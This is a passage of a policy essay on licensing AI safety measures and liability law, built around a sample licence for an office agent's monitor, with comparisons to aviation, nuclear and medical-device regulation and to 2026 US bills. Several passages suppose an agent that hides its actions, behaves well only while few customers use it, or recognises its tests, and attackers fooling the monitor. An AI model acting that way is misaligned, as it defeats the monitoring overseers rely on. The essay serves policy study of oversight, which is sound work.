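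A licence for this monitor might cover version 4 of the agent, with a fixed list of tools, doing routine maintenance for up to 1,000 businesses that keep daily backups. It would not cover hospitals, banks or power companies, and it would expire after six months. Its conditions could look like this:

| Premise | Monitoring | Event that suspends the licence |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees every action | The developer compares the monitor's log with each customer's own system log every day | An irreversible action is missing from the monitor's log |
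| The monitor catches at least 99% of harmful actions | Outside testers plant 300 harmful actions a month in copies of customers' systems, using new methods each time | The monitor misses three or more in a month |
| A hold takes effect before any damage | The developer runs weekly drills | The agent completes an action that the monitor had held |
| Planted actions resemble the harmful actions the agent would really take | No direct test exists, so the developer reports every real incident within 72 hours | The agent takes a harmful action of a kind the testers never planted |

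During a suspension, the agent could still read files, but a person would have to approve every change it made. A fallback like this matters because a regulator will hesitate to use a power that stops work in a thousand offices.

The threshold of three misses is a compromise. If one miss were enough, a monitor that catches 99.9% of harmful actions would lose its licence in about 26% of months (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). With a threshold of three, that monitor would lose its licence about once in 280 months, while a monitor that catches only 98% would lose it in 94% of months. A monitor that catches exactly 99% would lose it in more than half of months, so the developer would need one that catches somewhat more than that.

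The last premise in the table is an unverified inference, and the licence handles it mainly by capping the number of customers. Suppose a hidden flaw causes one severe accident a month for every 10,000 customers. With 100,000 customers, there would be ten accidents a month, but with 1,000 there would be about one every ten months. Six months without an accident at the lower number would provide 6,000 customer-months of evidence. By the rule of three, the accident rate would then probably be below 1 in 2,000 per customer each month, and the regulator might raise the cap to 5,000. Another six months without an accident would lower that upper bound to 1 in 12,000.

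That reasoning fails if accidents are not independent. An attacker who found one flaw might hit every customer on the same day, and an agent that behaved well only while it had few customers would pass each stage.

### Measures, models and companies

American aviation has licences at three levels. The FAA certifies airlines as fit to operate, certifies aircraft designs, and approves individual items such as seats and collision-warning units.

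Licensing an AI company would cover its security, its staff and what it does with models before release, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But a well-run company can still build a bad monitor. Licensing a model requires somebody to judge the whole safety argument. If they simply approve it, nobody can later tell which steps the approval relied on, or which new finding should lead to its withdrawal.

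A regulator that licenses each safety measure separately can miss how the measures affect each other. If the developer built the monitor from the same base model as the agent it watches, the two may share a blind spot. Small doubts about each step in the safety argument also add up. A regulator should therefore license the model as a whole and attach conditions for each measure to the licence.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors in roughly this way. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications that list the equipment that must be working for the plant to run. For example, a plant has emergency diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the grid fails, and its operators typically test each one every month. If one of two generators stops working, they usually have 72 hours to fix it before they must start shutting the reactor down, although some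 plants have longer. The NRC does not have to show that the reactor has become dangerous to require this. Operators can make minor changes without permission, but they need a licence amendment for any change that would more than minimally raise the likelihood of an accident.

A licence condition on a generator is easy to monitor because the generator either starts or it doesn't. The first three premises in the sample licence are also fairly easy to monitor, but the fourth is not, and no reactor licence offers a good model for it.

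### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds, and the FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 on that basis.

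In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly set off MCAS.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing a sensor failure. The test pilots felt the stabiliser move but did not face the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

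In 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported that Boeing had contrary evidence as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the assumption, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX.

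The FAA's approval of MCAS was out of date before the 737 MAX entered service. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Many of the FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not understand it. Under a conditional licence, a change of that size would have ended the approval of the earlier version.

After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, which again relied on the assumption that pilots would react in time. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash, two days after China did. If the certificate had named pilots' reaction time as a premise, and a crash in which pilots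 failed to control MCAS as grounds for suspension, the FAA would have had to justify keeping the aircraft in the air.

The American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months and by most estimates cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had defrauded the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for victims' families, and the criminal penalty was only $244 million. After prosecutors accused Boeing of breaching that agreement, Boeing made a new one worth $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The families were still able to sue Boeing even though the FAA had certified the plane.

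Boeing had far more reason to fear a long grounding than the criminal penalty, but it still did not test the assumption properly, perhaps because nobody there expected the aircraft to be grounded. A suspension rule known in advance might have been a better deterrent.

### What Congress is considering

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Three years later, four federal legislative proposals and one voluntary accord would each give outsiders some role in checking frontier models. None would create a licence for individual safety measures, though some come closer than others.

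Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it is the only one of these proposals that would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations, not the government, would test the models. The Act would license models, and regulators could make each licence conditional by specifying the premises it rests on and the events that would suspend it.

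The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards regulating measures. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined it in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since published a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also make a developer limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Human oversight is a safety measure, so this power would let CAISI set conditions much like those in the sample licence. The draft also has liability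 provisions.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would mainly license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check the models. An applicant would submit its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The government would have to revoke the licence if, among other things, "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". This condition would be useful in a licence for a safety measure too.

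The July bill is weaker on what the verifiers would look for. They would assess whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Large benefits could then excuse a large risk even if a cheap precaution could remove most of it, as when a court applies Hand's formula to a whole release. For the office agent, verifiers would also need a probability nobody has measured.

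FRONTIER also reverses the logic of a conditional licence, because the restriction on a model expires unless renewed, rather than the permission to release it. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A step that nobody can check would therefore usually count in the developer's favour. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues note.

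Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government even less power. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm from not blocking it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who called the contents "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

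In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait works like a licence condition, because it bars one use of a model for a limited time. But it would end on schedule, even if nobody had learned whether the model was safe. It would be more useful if the developer also had to show particular results before it ended.

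The White House has relied on its voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3 its task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by December 31, and must write its internal control standards and set up an independent board by January 31, 2027, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of a Semafor report. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check. The accord does not specify which "critical areas" the new controls must monitor, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

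| Proposal | What needs approval | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No separate licence, but models must meet federal standards, which could include particular measures | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The verifiers | Licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, temporarily |
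| Anthropic's leaked draft | Nothing | Self-certified evaluators | A federal judge |
| Amodei's November plan | No licence, but the government could block training | Outside testers and evaluators inside labs | The government |
| White House accord | Nothing | Auditors the companies hire | Nobody, under the accord itself |

The European Union's AI Act also lets developers release general-purpose models without a license, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

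### Delay and cost

Licensing can take years. The American company NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for approval of a small nuclear reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's technical review then ran from March 2017 to August 2020. Frontier developers would release many generations of models in that time.

Reviews of individual measures should be much quicker. If six companies each need licences for five measures and update their models every two months, the regulator must do 180 reviews a year. If each review takes four person-months, as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case did, that requires 60 full-time reviewers. At $500 an hour, they would cost about $58 million a year, which a fee of just under $10 million per company would cover. The July FRONTIER bill's strictest duties apply only to developers that have spent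 at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be less than 0.3% of such a developer's average yearly spending. Finding 60 qualified reviewers with no ties to the industry would be much harder than paying them.

Delay costs more. If the office agent is worth $100 million a month to its users, a six-week wait costs $150 million. To justify that, the review would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by 1.5 percentage points, far more than the total risk in most of the estimates so far. The regulator should therefore do most of its work during training and testing, so that a finished model does not have to wait for review. It should also let developers install urgent security fixes immediately and review them afterwards.

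Congress may cause a longer delay than any regulator. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. A developer that releases a new version every two months would release nine in those 18 months.

### Who controls the regulator?

Regulators can become too sympathetic to the companies they oversee, a problem economists call capture. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by the end of the year so workers could check the reactor's lid for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed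 to wait largely to spare the owner money. Officials find it easier to put off a shutdown left to their judgement than one that a licence requires after 72 hours.

Private auditors have their own reasons to be lenient, because the developer pays them and can replace them. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects that under Anthropic's draft they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The July FRONTIER bill bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. That seems better, because an auditor could then fail a model without losing its next contract.

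Government evaluators avoid this conflict of interest, but they answer to politicians. A president could use licences to punish a company that had criticised the administration. Hashim thinks fear of such treatment shaped Anthropic's draft, because the executive branch had already targeted the company. Published licence conditions offer some protection, since the company could show a court that it had met them all. The protection is weaker if the conditions are vague, such as a requirement that the model be "safe".

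Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators negotiating a bill in September disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted on a role for government experts. A reasonable division would have private organisations run most of the tests, while the regulator pays them, repeats a sample of their work and decides on the licence.

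### When the model changes

A licence for version 4 of the office agent gives little assurance about version 5, which may be better at hiding its actions. But if every small update needs a new approval, developers will either delay useful fixes or report large changes as small ones.

A partial answer comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which since 2022 has been able to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. For example, the maker of an AI tool that reads scans can specify how it will retrain the tool and which tests the new version must pass. If it keeps to the plan, it can release the update without seeking approval again. The developer of the office agent could get similar permission to retrain the monitor, provided the retrained version passed the monthly tests. A new agent would still need a new licence. If two thirds of updates fell within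 such plans, the work would need 20 reviewers instead of 60.

Somebody still has to decide which changes are too big for the plan. The July FRONTIER bill calls for a new risk assessment after a "significant change in how such model is deployed", such as a new feature. That trigger would miss changes the developer didn't make, such as customers connecting the agent to more sensitive systems or attackers learning to fool the monitor. An expiry date is a crude remedy, but it works even if nobody notices the change.

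The regulator must also follow up on the conditions it sets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 313 studies that the FDA had ordered since 2007 as conditions of approving devices. In early 2015 more than half were still under way, and more than a quarter of those were behind schedule. The devices generally stayed on sale in the meantime. For an AI licence, a missed report should suspend the approval automatically, because the developer may have moved on to another model before anybody asks for the report.

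### False reassurance

Customers may take a licence as proof that an agent is safe and stop taking their own precautions. Until 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved the implants' design and the manufacturer's quality system. It visited the factory, usually with notice, and did not test the silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

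Most patients presumably thought somebody had checked what was inside. A business that hears a frontier developer has "external safety auditors" could make the same mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups warned Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want the government to require audits and set the standards.

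A binding standard can still leave out the important question, and enforcing it would not fix that. A regulator can at least use a licence to state plainly what nobody has verified. The sample licence could require the developer to tell each customer that no test shows how the monitor performs against harmful actions nobody has thought of, and that the customer must keep daily backups. Some customers would ignore the notice, but the backups would be a condition of using the agent, and the developer could check that they exist.

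### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, suspending the licence does not stop people from using the model. Anyone with a copy can run it without the monitor or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A licence for an open-weight model would therefore have to rely on premises that stay true whatever users do, such as that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack even after retraining. Developers find such claims especially hard to support.

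A strict licensing rule could thus amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. That would hurt researchers who study models' inner workings and small companies that can't afford to depend on a frontier developer. The July FRONTIER bill limits the effect by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also treats publishing the weights as a substantial modification that needs its own risk assessment, so a developer could not simply reuse its assessment of the version it hosts.

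A regulator could let a developer offer a model on its own servers first, under conditions, and publish the weights after a year without a suspension. That year would reveal some of what the model can do, but much less of what it could do after people retrained it. American licences also would not bind a foreign developer that published weights abroad. Congress could still require American businesses to run such models only behind a licensed monitor. This would reduce accidents at companies that obey the law, but it would not hinder attackers.

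## Should an approval or a published report block lawsuits?

If a regulator licenses the office agent and the agent then wipes a customer's records, the developer will argue that it did what the government asked. An American court might disregard that argument or treat it as decisive, depending on the product, the state and the wording of the statute. Some legislators would also protect a developer that has only published a safety report. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour because it protects a company that has met listed requirements.

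### From no effect to immunity

| Effect of approval | Example | What an injured person can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Judges in some surgical-mesh trials kept the device's quick federal clearance from the jury | Anything |
| Evidence of care | The usual American rule | A careful company would have done more than the regulator required |
| Presumption of care | Texas, for products a federal agency approved before sale | The agency's review was inadequate, or the company withheld or misrepresented information |
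| Immunity | Michigan's former rule for drugs approved by the FDA | Very little, apart from fraud or bribery |

A bare presumption of care changes little, because the claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The Texas rule has more force because it limits how the claimant can respond.

A 1995 Michigan law protected drug companies from lawsuits over drugs the FDA had approved. The law made an exception for companies that had deceived or bribed the FDA, but in 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found the wrongdoing. The law therefore protected companies that had made honest mistakes, as well as those that had lied without the FDA catching them. Michigan repealed it in 2023.

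### Riegel and Wyeth

Congress can override state law, including the right to sue under it. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Two Supreme Court decisions a year apart reached opposite results on whether FDA approval pre-empted state-law suits.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on the label. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process for devices, which averaged about 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected Riegel's claims about the design and label. A 1976 statute stops states from adding to the federal safety requirements for devices, and the Court held that the duties a jury enforces count as state requirements.

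Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid that method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for Levine because Congress had passed no clause blocking such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and FDA rules let the manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval.

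The results differ mainly because of the wording of the statutes and the company's freedom to act. The depth of review does not explain the difference, because the FDA reviews new drugs thoroughly too. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), makers of generic drugs defeated similar claims because they had to copy the brand-name label and could not strengthen it themselves. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or the generic drug.

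For medical devices, though, the depth of review did matter. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a process averaging 20 hours, in which it mainly checked whether a device was equivalent to one already on sale. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly 640 hours, which falls between the two kinds of device review.

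A developer that runs the office agent on its own servers can usually add a safeguard overnight, so its position is closer to Wyeth's than to a generic manufacturer's. That would change if its licence barred it from altering the monitor without permission, which is another reason to let developers install urgent fixes before the regulator reviews them.

Under *Riegel*, patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the federal requirements. Pre-emption under a similar rule for the sample licence would give the developer the most protection on the step that nobody could check. A customer could sue if the developer had skipped its daily comparison of logs, but would have no claim if the developer had met every condition and the planted actions turned out not to resemble the agent's real ones.

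In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a heart defibrillator wire that was prone to fracture. A federal judge dismissed patients' claims over the wire in 2009 because the FDA had approved it. Medtronic later agreed to pay up to $268 million to settle, but the dismissal had taken away most of the patients' bargaining power.

### What Congress might override

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would not override laws on the use or deployment of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everybody. But a developer could argue that a negligence verdict about how it trained a model regulates development.

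Small differences in a statute's wording could decide that argument. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard after a boat's propeller killed his wife. Congress had barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Court held that this phrase did not cover injury claims. The word "requirement" in the statute on medical devices did cover such claims.

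Courts can also block some lawsuits even when Congress has said it is preserving them. Under the statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), meeting federal car-safety standards did not exempt anyone from liability. The Supreme Court still blocked a claim over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a regulator deliberately let AI developers choose among several kinds of monitoring, a developer could make the same argument.

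Stan reports that the bill senators were negotiating in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A federal duty would make up for lost state claims only if injured people could sue to enforce it.

### Immunity for publishing a report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" without requiring a regulator's approval. The bill defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have been protected if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had "adhered to" the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally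 or recklessly.

The bill required a summary of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, but it did not require any of them to be adequate. A developer could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Somebody ought to test that inference too. The bill's only ban on false statements covered certificates that some developers would file with the state's Attorney General, not the published reports.

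Under the threshold, a developer could have owed less because its accident was worse. If a careless developer's agent had caused a $900 million cyberattack, the victims could have sued for negligence, but if the damage had reached $1.1 billion, they would have had to prove recklessness or intent.

OpenAI testified for the bill in April. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). That was an exaggeration, because the bill would still have allowed liability for smaller harms and reckless conduct. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, soon said that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive (PPC Land, 2026).

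*It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the safe harbour and had merely been silent about it. OpenAI endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, instead. SB 3444 never got out of committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### Lummis's bill and Dean Ball's proposals

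Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower exchange in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI to serve their clients. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the main instructions that govern its behaviour, and update them within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the model can fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

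This is fairer to victims than SB 3444, because a patient could still sue the doctor. It also makes sense for risks that a doctor can manage, such as a known tendency to misread certain scans. But if the developer can't tell whether its model behaves in use as it did in tests, publishing more about the model will not enable the doctor to tell either.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, described several possible bargains in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. Or companies or a standards body could set best practices, and the law would protect any developer that met them. A start-up with a different approach could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. California's SB 813 would have similarly protected developers that complied with third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers'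 *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use, with terms that reflect the risk. A florist might get generous cover from the developer and a hospital much less. In exchange for offering these contracts, developers would be immune from tort claims. A reader objected that bystanders have no contract with the developer. Ball did suggest that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but bystanders would have no say in the terms. He accepts that the system would not suit catastrophic risks.

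### Predictability and false premises

Predictability is the best argument for a safe harbour. Two juries can reach different verdicts on the same safety case, and a developer cannot know in advance which it will get. AI Frontiers adds that judges without technical expertise could shape how companies build AI. Ball notes that Congress limited liability for products such as Covid vaccines, and thinks such limits help new technologies develop. But people injured by those vaccines can apply to a federal compensation programme, whereas SB 3444 offered victims nothing in exchange.

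A safe harbour can also improve safety if it requires the right things. Negligence law gives a developer a reason to buy the $20 million programme that cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.2%. Under SB 3444, a developer that skipped the programme would have owed nothing unless it was reckless, so the programme would have been just an expense. A safe harbour that required the programme by name would restore the developer's reason to buy it, and make that reason clearer than a jury could.

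A legislature can require a backup system or a monthly test, but nobody knows which measure would be enough for an unverified inference. The developer can describe the inference accurately, follow its own protocol and publish everything on time, and the inference can still be false. A safe harbour then moves the loss to people who had no part in the decision. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. Granting immunity for paperwork would encourage this.

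Protection from lawsuits should depend on what somebody has checked. If a regulator examined and approved the monitor's response time, courts could reasonably presume that the developer took due care on that point, unless it had withheld contrary evidence. They should not presume this for a premise that the regulator accepted without checking. To encourage disclosure, legislators could also rule out punitive damages, but not compensation, for harm from a risk that the developer had openly described and tried to limit.

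### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois require disclosure without offering immunity in return. The main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
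|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for most breaches | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Not expressly barred, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties | Barred | Barred |

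The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It excuses a false statement only if the statement was both honest and "reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis by the California Assembly shows that amendments added this exception and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted version of SB 315, copies the ban and the exception. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar ban in New York.

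The penalties are small: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. California and Illinois also prohibit smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, but a developer could do so while relying on a false premise.

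Victims may get more from these laws indirectly. The California and Illinois acts preserve existing rights and remedies, so neither a published report nor a clean audit blocks an ordinary negligence claim. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the barred lawsuits are those for breaking the disclosure act itself. A claimant can still use the report to show what the developer knew, or the framework to show what it promised to do. California courts can also presume carelessness if a defendant broke a safety law and so caused the kind of injury that law was meant to prevent. Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A claimant could cite that too, though it creates no right to sue.

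Developers choose what goes into their frameworks, which weakens all of this. A promise to plant 300 harmful actions a month as tests is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing." Regulators will have to require specific promises, or the most careful developers will carry the most legal risk.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

Many statements in a safety report are opinions, such as "we believe the chance of a severe accident is below 1 in 10,000". In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when an opinion misleads. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares in 2005, it told investors it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks.

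The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it was formed. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer, or knows that the government disagrees. Investors would assume the company had a better basis for its belief. They would not expect it to mention every doubt, such as a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

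Suppose the office agent's developer publishes its 1-in-10,000 estimate and presents it as the result of extensive testing. If nobody at the company had checked whether the model recognised its tests, the estimate would probably be misleading, because readers would assume that somebody had. It would probably also be misleading if the report left out that outside evaluators had rejected the inference. If only one of seven reviewers had doubts, the report might not need to mention them.

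Now suppose the report says plainly that no test shows how the monitor performs against unfamiliar actions, and that the estimate relies on the developer's judgement. Readers would not be misled, even if the agent was just as dangerous. Under *Omnicare*, a company benefits from disclosing its reasons, even if they are bad. The state laws go a little further, because their exception does not cover insincere or unreasonable statements. Courts might use Kagan's reasoning to decide what is reasonable.

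Borrowing it would not be simple. Investors know roughly what legal advice involves, so a court can judge what support they would expect for a statement about the law. But nobody has settled what checks should support a statement that an AI model is safe.

### Who could sue over a misleading report

*Omnicare* concerned a statute that protects investors, not people injured by a product. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. An internal review had already found that MCAS posed a safety problem, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charge that it had misled investors, and the money was for shareholders, not the victims' families.

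Advertising law may fit safety claims better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about a product before making them. A company that admits its evidence is weak may still violate this rule if its claim implies that the product is safe. Only the FTC can enforce its statute, but many states let customers sue under similar laws.

An injured person who never read the safety report may also have a claim. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), several school districts had strongly recommended an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a student accused him of molesting her. California's Supreme Court let her sue the districts that had written misleading letters, because the new employer had relied on those letters and the danger to students was foreseeable.

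A patient could make a similar argument if a hospital chose the office agent because of a misleading report and the agent then deleted the patient's allergy records, leading to the wrong treatment. The patient would have to prove that the hospital relied on the report and would otherwise have acted differently. A business that lost only money would have a harder case, because courts usually limit such claims to the people the developer meant to inform. If nobody relied on the report, the victim would have only an ordinary negligence claim, with its problems of proof.

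## Should developers pay for risk they could not measure?

A victim who has to prove carelessness will often lose if the harm came through a step in the developer's safety argument that nobody could check. Legislators or courts could instead make the developer pay whether or not it was careless. One reason to do so is that the developer, unlike the victims, chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it.

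Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, for an expected loss of $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer owes nothing unless the disaster happens, and then it owes more than any company could pay. Gabriel Weil therefore proposes collecting the $10 million earlier, by increasing the damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A government could also charge the developer $10 million before the release. Both approaches require someone to estimate the probability of the disaster, whereas under strict liability the court only has to establish what happened.

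### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

American judges usually decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" by consulting the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The second edition (1977) lists six factors to weigh. The third (2010) requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

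Two of the six factors are how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Under the third edition, a small chance of an enormous harm can be enough. For blasting, a judge can estimate the likelihood from the record of damaged houses. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid could clearly do enormous harm, but a judge would have to take its probability from experts, whose estimates may differ by a factor of thousands.

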